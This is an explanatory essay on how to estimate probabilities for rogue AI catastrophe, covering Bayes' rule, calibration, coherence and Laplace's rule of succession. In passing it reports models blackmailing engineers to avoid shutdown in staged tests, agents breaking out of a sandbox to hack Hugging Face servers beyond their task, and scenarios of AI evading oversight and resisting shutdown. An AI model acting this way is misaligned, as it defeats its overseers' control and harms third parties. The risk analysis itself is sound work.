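# Probability estimates for rogue AI and other unprecedented events when data are scarce

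## Probabilities for events that have never happened

People sometimes estimate the probability of an event that has never happened and has no close precedent. The best-known current example is the chance that artificial intelligence escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned that day. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). He called the risk from existing models low and, according to GDN Online, did not explain how AI would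 kill people. Manx Radio reported that he was worried about AI building a smarter version of itself, which he thought was happening faster than expected.

Many readers asked what the 10% was based on. Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, and Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, both answered that it was not based on data. The next day the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, about the figure. He said it seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (The News International, *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning*, 2026). In the same interview he called a figure of 1% silly, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026) reported in *"AI教父"辛顿*.

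Someone who doesn't know how to estimate the chance can still consistently call 10% reasonable and 1% silly, because a person can have grounds for rejecting some numbers without having grounds for choosing a single one. But the listener then needs to know which numbers Hinton would reject and why, and he has given several over the years. When CBS asked him in March 2023, he laughed and said somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", according to the transcript posted as *Geoffrey Hinton*. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) reports that by April 2024 he was saying more than 50%. In October 2026, after Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called his figure unscientific, Hinton repeated a range of 10% to 20% for the next few decades. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reported that he said he was not predicting anything, but wanted to convey that something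 extremely serious might really happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

### What counts as rogue AI

In a rogue AI scenario, AI systems act against their operators' wishes, nobody can stop them, and they cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Herb Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, described how a powerful system might evade oversight, copy itself, resist shutdown, and then attack infrastructure or help to produce a biological weapon. Hinton told the BBC that such a system would not need to act in the physical world, because it could cause chaos just by talking to people.

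The condition about operators' wishes excludes cases where a terrorist uses an obedient AI to design a virus. Researchers usually call that misuse, and it may be just as deadly. The condition about stopping excludes every incident so far.

People in the field often ask each other for their "p(doom)", an informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Scribner found that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, distinguished between two of these outcomes. He expected people to permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted him as writing that in that case "most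 people could die". A person could put the loss of control at 30% and extinction at 3% without contradiction.

As the AI researcher Nathan Lambert granted in his newsletter Interconnects, Hubinger's 10% was at least for a clear event, AI killing all humans within ten years. That event only partly overlaps with rogue AI. Hubinger's words could cover terrorists killing everyone with a virus that an AI had designed for them, which would not be rogue AI. His estimate also excludes cases of rogue AI in which AI systems take permanent control but leave most people alive. It is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the probability of rogue AI.

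Restating a forecast can change its deadline as easily as the event it describes. Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036, but Shendruk gave his deadline as 2030, which is closer to what Coxon had written about the end of the decade. Hinton's own figures, 10% for ten years and 10% to 20% for a few decades, are consistent only if the later decades together add at most ten percentage points.

### What evidence exists

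Some of the evidence comes from laboratory tests. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that models in staged scenarios have tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down, and that Hinton treats this as an early sign of trouble. Such tests show that a model can behave this way under conditions the testers chose, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

Real incidents avoid that difficulty. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Lambert wrote that OpenAI did not learn of some of the hacks for weeks. He still took a fairly calm view of the agents, the AI programs that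 carried out the attack, because he thought they were trying to finish a task people had given them, with skills nobody knew they had. A reader of his essay objected that the agents knew the hacking was out of scope and that this rarely stopped them, quoting an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no high-severity incident. The computer scientist Cal Newport cited this result in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* as a reason for less alarm. But he also argued that the dangerous agents are a narrow class that have hacking tools and few restrictions and run for days without supervision. Clean records from ordinary coding agents are therefore weak evidence about the dangerous ones.

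Much of this debate depends on arguments about incentives. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has more power, so Hinton expects capable AI systems to acquire self-preservation and power as subgoals. Bensinger and colleagues, who write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, add that superintelligent systems would very probably pursue goals, and very probably the wrong ones. Another argument is that AI companies fear falling behind if they slow down. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) described the debate as layers of arguments, answers to them, and answers to the answers. He used to hold that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now places his old arguments in the bottom layer, and says he is still far too uncertain to press a position on anyone else.

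The history of technology gives reasons both for and against worrying about rogue AI. Bensinger and colleagues recount that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. This is evidence against the hope that machines will stay at human level for long. But some fears about new technology have proved unfounded. *On AI Doom* gives the example of Manhattan Project physicists who worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and who correctly calculated that it would not. They had a theory to calculate with, however, and no comparably strong theory exists for the behaviour of superintelligent systems.

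No rogue AI catastrophe has ever happened. The *2026 International AI Safety Report*, which Scribner cites, judged that current systems could not cause a loss of human control.

### Frequency and credence

"Probability" has two common meanings, and much of the quarrel over Hubinger's number comes from confusing them. A frequency is the share of cases in which something happens, such as one crash in several million flights. As Shendruk pointed out, that figure is based on more than a century of aviation records. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.1 thinks rain is as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Hubinger's "I personally think" shows that his 10% is a credence. Gold recognised this but complained that the public would take it for something else.

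The two meanings of probability give the same number when records are good. A passenger who knows the crash rate, and nothing special about today's flight, should adopt that rate as her credence. Hinton's comparison with the car is persuasive partly because listeners imagine a car with a record of rolling over. People can hold a credence about rogue AI, but there is no record to compare it with.

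Uncertainty also has two sources, randomness and ignorance. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss. So does a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, if we have no hint as to which. But the chance of getting heads on both of the next two tosses is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the trick coin. We could predict every future toss of the trick coin after looking at it once, while looking at the fair coin wouldn't help us predict even its next toss.

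Much of the uncertainty about rogue AI comes from a lack of knowledge. A given method either can or cannot keep a superintelligent system to its makers' intentions, but people do not yet know which. Some uncertainty also comes from chance, such as whether the right engineer is awake when an alarm goes off.

The arithmetic depends on how much of a probability reflects chance and how much reflects ignorance. Suppose ten companies each build a system with a 10% chance of disaster. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten companies use the same method, and the 10% expresses doubt about whether that method works at all, the probability stays at 10%. Axios noted that inside the labs a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, in which case it mostly reflects the speaker's ignorance.

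### How evidence should move a credence

Ignorance can shrink, and Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a credence. The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The prior is the credence a person holds before taking the new evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

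new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A woman comes home on a weekday afternoon and wonders whether her flatmate is back early. That happens on about one such day in five, so her prior is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. She sees the kitchen light on. The light is on 90% of the time when the flatmate is home and 15% of the time when the flatmate is out, because one of them forgot to turn it off. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 15, which is 6. Multiplying the prior odds by 6 gives new odds of 6 to 4, a credence of 60%.

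Counting afternoons gives the same answer. Out of 100 such afternoons, the flatmate is home on 20, and the light is on for 18 of those. She is out on the other 80, and the light is on for 12 of those. The light is therefore on for 30 afternoons, and she is home on 18 of them, or 60%.

Now the woman notices that her flatmate's shoes are missing from the hall. They are missing on 20% of the days when the flatmate is home and on 80% of the days when she is out, a ratio of one quarter. The odds that the flatmate is home fall from 6 to 4 to 6 to 16, a credence of about 27%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the light and the shoes are separate clues, meaning that once the flatmate's whereabouts are known, neither clue makes the other more likely. Ten newspaper stories about the same break-in don't meet this condition, so they count as one clue.

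For rogue AI there are no past cases to count, so the prior and the likelihood ratio both come from judgement. Bayes' rule still helps to show where people disagree. The ratio compares how probable something like the Hugging Face break-in was if current methods are leading to a catastrophe with how probable it was if they are not. Lambert reads the incident as persistent agents overdoing an assigned task. On that reading it is fairly probable either way, and the ratio is not far above 1. Someone who gives more weight to the agents ignoring a limit they understood will set the ratio higher.

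If past AI systems were too weak to cause a catastrophe, the absence of one so far is little evidence that later systems will be safe. We would almost certainly have seen none whether or not later systems turn out to be deadly, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the credence in a future catastrophe should hardly change.

Odds also give a better sense of how far apart two estimates are. Moving from the 1% that Hinton called silly to 10% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 11, while moving from 10% to 50% takes a ratio of 9. The gap between 1% and 10% is therefore wider when measured by the evidence needed to cross it.

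### Calibration

A person can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still start from a bad prior. The usual check on the resulting probabilities is calibration, which is how closely they match how often such events occur. If a weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on 200 days and it rains on about 60 of them, her 30% forecasts are well calibrated. Calibration has to be judged over many forecasts, because one wet or dry day cannot prove a 30% forecast wrong. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. Someone who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

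Scoring a forecast requires a checkable outcome and a deadline, both of which the psychologist Philip Tetlock insisted on in his research on expert prediction. Hubinger supplied both, which most pundits do not. But when the outcome is the death of all humans, the economist Tim Harford writes in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), "set a deadline and wait" is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic". Forecasters also cannot build up a record of predicting human extinction, because there is no set of such events to forecast.

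### Two questions

Hinton's remark to the BBC touched on two questions that need separate answers. The first is what the speaker believes, and on how much evidence. The second is what another informed person could reasonably believe. If a speaker answers both with one range, say 2% to 30%, listeners have to guess whether it reflects the speaker's own uncertainty or the views they consider reasonable in others.

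There can be almost no room for reasonable disagreement about a probability even when very little evidence supports it. Everyone who knows the set-up of the trick coin should give heads 50%, but one glance at the coin would move that to 0 or 100%. A jury can be in the opposite position. After six weeks of testimony, each juror's belief may rest on so much evidence that one more witness would barely shift it, yet two careful jurors who heard every word may still disagree about whether the defendant did it.

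## Whether a probability for rogue AI means anything

Those two questions only matter if a probability for rogue AI means something. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should give such numbers no weight. They asked readers to imagine them announcing an 80% probability that aliens would land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would take that figure seriously without evidence, and they think a p(doom) should be treated the same way.

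### Past cases, theory and judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic of a probability estimate. She can point to past cases, derive the estimate from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgment.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the accidents of similar drivers, such as everyone in the same city. Those drivers form a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to supply a base rate (how often the event happened among them). Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by a fifth, which an insurer can tolerate. It is harder to choose a reference class in politics. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could still look at failed negotiations, states that had left international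 agreements, or forced changes of currency.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they think an AI catastrophe is much further from anything on record than a Greek exit from the eurozone was. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. In their view, these comparisons don't help with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

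A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ruined world agriculture, but scientists can estimate how often to expect one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extend the relationship between size and frequency to impacts larger than any they have seen. They can use nuclear test data and physics to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to destroy harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor found nothing comparable for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by guessing how many computations a brain performs. Even a correct estimate would not establish whether people could control such an AI.

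The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgment. She often can't explain her intuitions, so she asks us to trust her record. But if someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without giving reasons, that aliens would land this year, we wouldn't believe her, because skill at predicting elections isn't evidence of skill at predicting aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same applies to AI catastrophe, and add that ordinary scoring methods barely penalise a forecaster who greatly overstates the probability of very rare events.

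This argument is strong against presenting 10% as a measurement, but weaker against holding it as a credence. A judgment about rogue AI can draw on limited history and theory, such as laboratory tests, the Hugging Face break-in and arguments about incentives. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that judgment needs some such basis. They object that a forecaster who relies on judgment doesn't have to explain how she got from that basis to the number, so nobody else can check that step.

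### Reasons the public can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that acts on a probability estimate has to justify it, unlike someone who offers a racing tip that people can ignore. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, so that anyone can download and run them. The ban would place a heavy burden on some companies and researchers, who would be entitled to a reason they could examine, not just a report that a well-informed person put the probability at 10%.

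Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting AI catastrophe as an academic exercise, or in principle to giving probabilities to unique events. They think such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. They say their argument is empirical, and that better evidence could in theory change their minds about AI.

Courts separate what a person may believe from what the state may act on. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence points out that courts throw out good evidence, such as rumours about where the defendant was on the night of the crime. A juror who has heard the rumours might privately be 90% sure of his guilt and still have to acquit him. The post says science is similarly strict about evidence, which makes it slower to reach the truth than some far-sighted individuals. The delay is usually worth it because strict rules also keep out a lot of nonsense, but with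 rogue AI it could be fatal. Narayanan and Kapoor concede at the start of their essay that by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk arrives, it may be too late.

Even if the legitimacy argument is right about what a government owes its citizens, it doesn't settle what anyone should believe. A minister who accepts it could still privately put the probability of rogue AI at 10%, and could still fund research, since that restricts nobody.

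### Alexander's defence of the numbers

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has spent years defending probabilities for events that don't repeat. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he imagines experts who study whether people can land on Mars by 2050, find serious flaws in every planned rocket, and report that a landing is "very unlikely". The same words also describe much less likely events, such as a landing on Pluto by 2050 or a trip to the Andromeda galaxy. A space agency might go ahead at 25% and give up at 5%, but "unlikely" could mean either. Whole percentages let the experts choose from about a hundred levels of likelihood, instead of the four or five available in ordinary language.

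A probability for rogue AI can be useful even if it is rough. Someone who can only distinguish 1% from 10% from 50% still conveys more with one of those figures than with "unlikely". The usual objection is that the extra precision of a number is fake. In response, Alexander cites research on superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments on short-range questions. When they gave a figure like 23%, events happened closer to 23% of the time than to 20%, so the last digit carried information. But nobody has shown that anyone can tell 10% from 13% for rogue AI.

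Alexander also argues that skilled forecasters' numbers behave like probabilities, even on one-off questions. Suppose a client asks Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, whether Congress will impeach Joe Biden, and they answer 17%. The team is well calibrated, and other good forecasters, working separately, arrive at a similar figure. The figure rises when news makes impeachment more likely. An oil trader who relied on such figures would do better in the long run than one who picked numbers at random. If somebody insists that 17% still isn't a real probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and keep using it the same way. He estimated a 20% chance that AI would destroy all humans before 2100.

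The argument is weakest in moving from Samotsvety's 17% to his own 20%. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects that calibration is a property of a forecaster's whole record. Samotsvety's record is a reason to trust their 17% for an impeachment, but it contains nothing like human extinction. In answer to "shmrobability", the essay argues that people should stop multiplying the figure by billions of lives in cost-benefit calculations if it is a rough impression, and that it has to meet the standards for policy inputs if it is meant to be a serious one.

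Alexander agrees that people should hold AI probabilities more lightly than probabilities about Mars or impeachment. He argues for stating them anyway, because refusing to give a number doesn't get rid of the belief. Almost everyone would reject 50% as too high for AI destroying the world, because they know that most technologies don't. Almost everyone would also rate AI as more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts. Such a person already has a rough estimate, and Alexander thinks that stating it involves no claim to special knowledge. He uses coin examples to show that a probability isn't meant to convey how much the speaker knows.

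Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic, which puts their own limit at around 0.015%. They told the story to show that people turn vague fears into numbers and then back into vague feelings, and Khan's use of "optimist" is a fair example. But the story supports stating probabilities more than they intended, because without the 15%, nobody would have noticed how much her idea of optimism differed from theirs.

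### Bets that lose for certain

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that even if credences are only opinions, some sets of credences are better than others. Their argument treats a credence as a price. If my credence in a claim is 0.3, then 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, and I should be equally willing to buy or sell at that price.

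Under the rules of probability, no credence is below 0, a logical certainty gets 1, and if two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that anyone who prices bets by credences that break these rules is exposed to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

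Suppose someone has a credence of 0.51 that a claim is true and 0.51 that it is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bookmaker sells him two tickets for 51 cents each, one that pays $1 if the claim is true and one that pays $1 if it is false. He spends $1.02 and will get back exactly $1, so he is certain to lose two cents.

The trap also works when the credences add up to less than 100%. Suppose a woman gives 10% to a rogue AI catastrophe by 2036 and 80% to no catastrophe, keeping the remaining 10% for "who knows". She would then sell a ticket on the catastrophe for 10 cents and a ticket on its absence for 80 cents, collecting 90 cents and having to pay out $1 either way. She cannot record her ignorance as a third outcome, because by 2036 the catastrophe will either have happened or not.

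Credences are called coherent if no finite set of bets at the prices they imply can guarantee a loss. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved that obeying the rules of probability is enough to make credences coherent.

One obvious objection is that a person can refuse to bet. Another is that the bookmaker might take the wrong side and hand an incoherent person a certain profit. A bet on human extinction is also absurd, because the winner would be dead before she could collect. A person should therefore pay nothing for that bet, however high her credence in extinction.

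These objections succeed if incoherence is bad only because it can lose money. But Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, which the loss of money only reveals. The man with two tickets values the pair at $1.02 while knowing that together they will pay exactly $1, and that is a mistake even if there is no bookmaker to exploit it.

Coherence catches errors that are easy to miss. A staff member at Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, wrote a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor which imagined two people with different credences in an AI catastrophe, one in a million and 10%. Then AI helps hackers to shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person goes up to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2%, because the first had given such an attack a probability of 1% and the second 80%. The example was meant to show how numbers reveal where two people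 differ, and it does. But the first person's credences don't fit together. A 1% chance of an attack, after which the risk would be one in a thousand, already contributes a risk of

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. That is ten times the total she started with. She must either start higher or move less. Had she said "negligible" before the attack and "small" after it, nobody could have found the mistake.

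Coherence does not determine what probability to give rogue AI. A person who gives rogue AI 0.1% and its absence 99.9% is coherent, and so is a person who gives them 95% and 5%. Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, called the logic of consistency the "lesser logic" and distinguished it from a larger one, the logic of discovery.

### Replies from both sides

The Metaculus staff member, whose employer has an obvious interest in the matter, also accused Narayanan and Kapoor of making forecasts of their own. The two had written that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of a catastrophe, and that governments should prefer policies suited to a range of possible estimates. Saying how much the risk would increase, or which range the policies should suit, requires numbers.

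The same reply used the Russian invasion of Ukraine to defend the way forecasts change over time. In December 2021, *Foreign Policy* wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, and on 9 February 2022 Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The combined forecast on Metaculus was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. A reader following the forecast would have been better prepared than one averaging the headlines. Still, this is one success, which a defender picked out afterwards. The forecasters could watch an army gathering at a border, and the question was settled within weeks. There is no comparable indicator for rogue AI, or at least none that people on both sides would accept.

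A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, then nobody can reliably say that it is tiny, or that restrictions would make things worse. The commenter agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but asked why they shouldn't also have to do some good if it is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated this in a footnote. They mention that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk, but say they find those reasons less persuasive and leave them aside. They argue that the burden of proof falls on high estimates because people who want to restrict others' freedom are citing them. That is a reasonable rule for a political dispute, but it doesn't affect how likely the catastrophe is, just as the presumption of innocence doesn't make a defendant less likely to be guilty. Someone who rejects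 10% as baseless and then plans as though the risk were zero is also relying on an estimate they haven't defended.

Much of the criticism in 2026 was about what the public hears. Gold accepts that probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, and objects only to publishing the probabilities. Harford described swapping p(doom) figures as a ritual, and recalled Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who tried to build on Isaac Newton's ideas. Babson's method didn't work especially well, but he succeeded by heavily advertising his better forecasts. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, compared today's warnings with the computer models of the 1970s, which used charts and numbers to support predictions of overpopulation and environmental collapse.

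Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, explains why the borrowed authority matters. Suppose your financial adviser tells you that your portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust, and later admits that he guessed. You would be angry even if 0.05% was his honest credence. Most probabilities people come across, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from a well-understood procedure, so you assumed that his did too and relied on it.

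The complaint is fair, and it applies well to Hubinger's post, which gave the figure without saying how he reached it. But warning people in words instead, as Gold wants researchers to do, would solve only part of the problem. If the head of alignment research at Anthropic says there is "a serious chance" that AI will kill everyone, his job title still gives the warning authority, and readers can no longer tell whether he means 1% or 50%.

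### Four things "meaningful" can mean

Some of these disputes continue because people mean different things by a "meaningful" probability. They may want it to be coherent, comparable with other people's numbers, responsive to evidence, or made by someone shown to be well calibrated on such questions.

A probability for rogue AI can be coherent, but whoever gives it has to check that it fits with her other probabilities. For instance, the probability she gives for rogue AI by 2050 can't be lower than the one she gives for rogue AI by 2036.

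A probability for rogue AI can also be compared with probabilities for other events, because they are all on the same scale. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, noted that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker, who is sceptical of such scenarios, joked that this made it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028, going by the price on a prediction market (where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens). Two estimates for rogue AI are comparable, though, only if they cover the same event and deadline and answer the same question. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suspects that part of the disagreement among experts comes from imprecise terms. An expert who hears "how likely is it?" will probably give a higher figure than one who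 hears "how certain are you that it will happen?"

A forecaster can make her probability for rogue AI respond to evidence by saying in advance which findings would change it. The Cosmos Institute argues that the world cannot correct a p(doom), because a believer can always swap one story about how AI kills everyone for another and adjust the figure to suit. That is true of a bare 10%, but less true when the forecaster has committed to what would change her mind. The Institute praises safety researchers for asking checkable questions, such as whether models that pass their safety tests behave differently when conditions change. A forecaster could announce that a clear yes would double her odds and a clear no would halve them. Experiments could then change her estimate without anyone having to wait for the catastrophe. Few people who give a p(doom) do this, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect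 that most forecasters' figures largely reflect what they already believed when they entered the field.

Nobody can show that a probability for rogue AI is well calibrated, because there are no past cases to score. A forecaster can build a record on shorter-term questions about AI, such as when a model will pass a given test, and a good record on those is some reason to listen to her about rogue AI. But it is much weaker evidence than a weather forecaster's record, which comes from repeatedly predicting the same kind of event.

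## Making a first estimate from few or no past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor complained that nobody can check how a forecaster gets from her evidence to her number. She can answer them by showing how she states exactly what she is forecasting, takes a base rate from whatever history exists, splits the scenario into steps and estimates each one, and then allows for the chance that her whole argument is mistaken. The number will still be rough, but a critic can point to the input that looks wrong.

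### Fixing the event, the deadline and the precautions

People use "loss of control" for different kinds of events. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer follow what the AI systems are doing, from active loss of control, in which the systems work against human oversight. It also describes a scale from "deviation", which does little harm and is easy to interrupt, to "strict" loss of control, which does great harm and is hard to interrupt. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as a deviation. On the loosest definition, then, loss of control has already happened, and a probability for it by 2036 has no clear meaning until the forecaster specifies a definition.

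The forecaster also has to choose between immediate damage and permanent loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats these as separate events, because people might recover from a catastrophe, or might lose any real say over their future without one. The probability of permanent loss is therefore a sum:

P(permanent loss) = P(permanent loss with a catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without one)

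Someone who estimates only the first term has left out part of the answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a very specific survey question about whether a catastrophe will occur by 2100. A catastrophe means that more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years, and forecasters have to assume that AI capabilities progress rapidly by 2030.

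Forecasters can easily forget to account for precautions. Some of the Institute's forecasters lowered their estimates because they expected warning events to bring in protective rules before the death toll reached 10%. Forecasters can count such rules when estimating what will happen, but must leave them out when estimating what would happen if companies carried on as they do now. The same person might answer 5% to the first question and 20% to the second.

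### Counting years without a catastrophe

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a short record. If the event has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens on the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that, before the first trial, every underlying chance between 0 and 1 was equally probable. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so an event that has never occurred still gets a probability above zero. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise and, as Norton recounts, immediately expressed the answer as a bet. According to Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, 5,000 years of sunrises gave him odds of about 1.8 million to 1 in favor of another.

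Suppose there has been no rogue AI catastrophe in n years. The chance of one next year is then 1/(n + 2), and the chance of another quiet year is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To find the chance of m quiet years in a row, we multiply:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the next m years is what remains:

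m / (n + m + 1)

Zabell (1989) gives the equivalent result for an urn of twenty balls. If the first ten drawn are all black, the chance that all twenty are black is 11/21.

The estimate from Laplace's rule depends heavily on when the forecaster starts counting. If she starts in 2016, when a machine first beat one of the world's best Go players, she has ten years without a catastrophe, and the chance of one in the next ten is 10/21, or 48%. If she starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, she has seventy such years, and the chance is 10/81, or 12%. Neither date is obviously right. Starting in 1956 lowers the estimate by including decades when no computer could have caused a catastrophe. But if only years with dangerous enough systems count, and the *International AI Safety Report* was right that current systems could not cause a loss of control, then there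 are no relevant years and the rule gives 10/11, or 91%.

The estimate also depends on the unit of time. Counting from 2016 in decades gives one decade without an event and one still to come, for a probability of one third. Counting in days gives almost exactly one half. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction. When there are no past events, it gives m/(n + m) whatever the unit, but it doesn't determine which year to start counting from.

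The British mathematician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different starting assumption, which puts more weight on chances close to 0 and close to 1. His version of the rule is

(s + ½) / (n + 1)

This roughly halves the estimate when the record is long and contains no catastrophes. Another option is to keep Laplace's method but set the first year's chance at 1 in k instead of 1 in 2, which changes the formula to m/(n + m + k − 1). The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next ten years under each assumption.

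| Starting assumption | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2016 | No relevant years yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 12% | 48% | 91% |
| Jeffreys | 6% | 29% | 82% |
| First year 1 in 100 | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| First year 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Seventy years of history change an estimate a lot if it starts at 50%, but hardly at all if it starts at 1 in 1,000. The estimates in the bottom rows barely depend on the start date, but only because the forecaster's starting probability largely determines them.

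*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule usually overstates the chance of unprecedented events because it gives them a 50% chance in the first time step. It recommends choosing a lower starting value based on similar cases or common sense. This seems right. As far as I know, no head of state has died by slipping on a banana peel since 1956, yet Laplace's rule would also give that a 12% chance in the next ten years.

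The rule of three gives the highest yearly chance that wouldn't make the clean record surprising. If the yearly chance were p, the chance of n quiet years would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. Seventy quiet years therefore suggest a ceiling of about 4% a year, which would still allow a 35% chance of a catastrophe over the next ten years. With only ten quiet years, the ceiling for the next ten is 95%, so the record rules out almost nothing. It would be a serious mistake to treat such a ceiling as a best guess, but it can be useful where the past resembles the future. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk, while most AI risks have too little data for such a check.

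### Choosing the reference class

A forecaster could also count major technologies instead of years. If she lists fifty and none has caused a global catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/52 chance of causing one, or about 2%. If she thinks only nuclear weapons and engineered viruses were powerful enough to belong on the list, the rule gives 1/4.

The shorter list is better only if its members could cause a catastrophe in much the same way as rogue AI, however frightening they are. Nuclear weapons have the destructive power but don't make plans or resist being dismantled. Animals driven to extinction by humans did face a more capable competitor, but they hadn't built it and couldn't test it first. I would therefore try several reference classes and keep the range of answers instead of looking for the one correct class. I would also choose the classes before doing the arithmetic,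 since it is easy to find one that supports the answer one already had.

### Why ignorance doesn't mean 50%

The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when there is no reason to favour any of them. People sometimes rely on it to argue that we should give an event 50% if we know nothing about it. The principle works for the trick coin because we know that the coin has either two heads or two tails, and we have no reason to think one more likely than the other.

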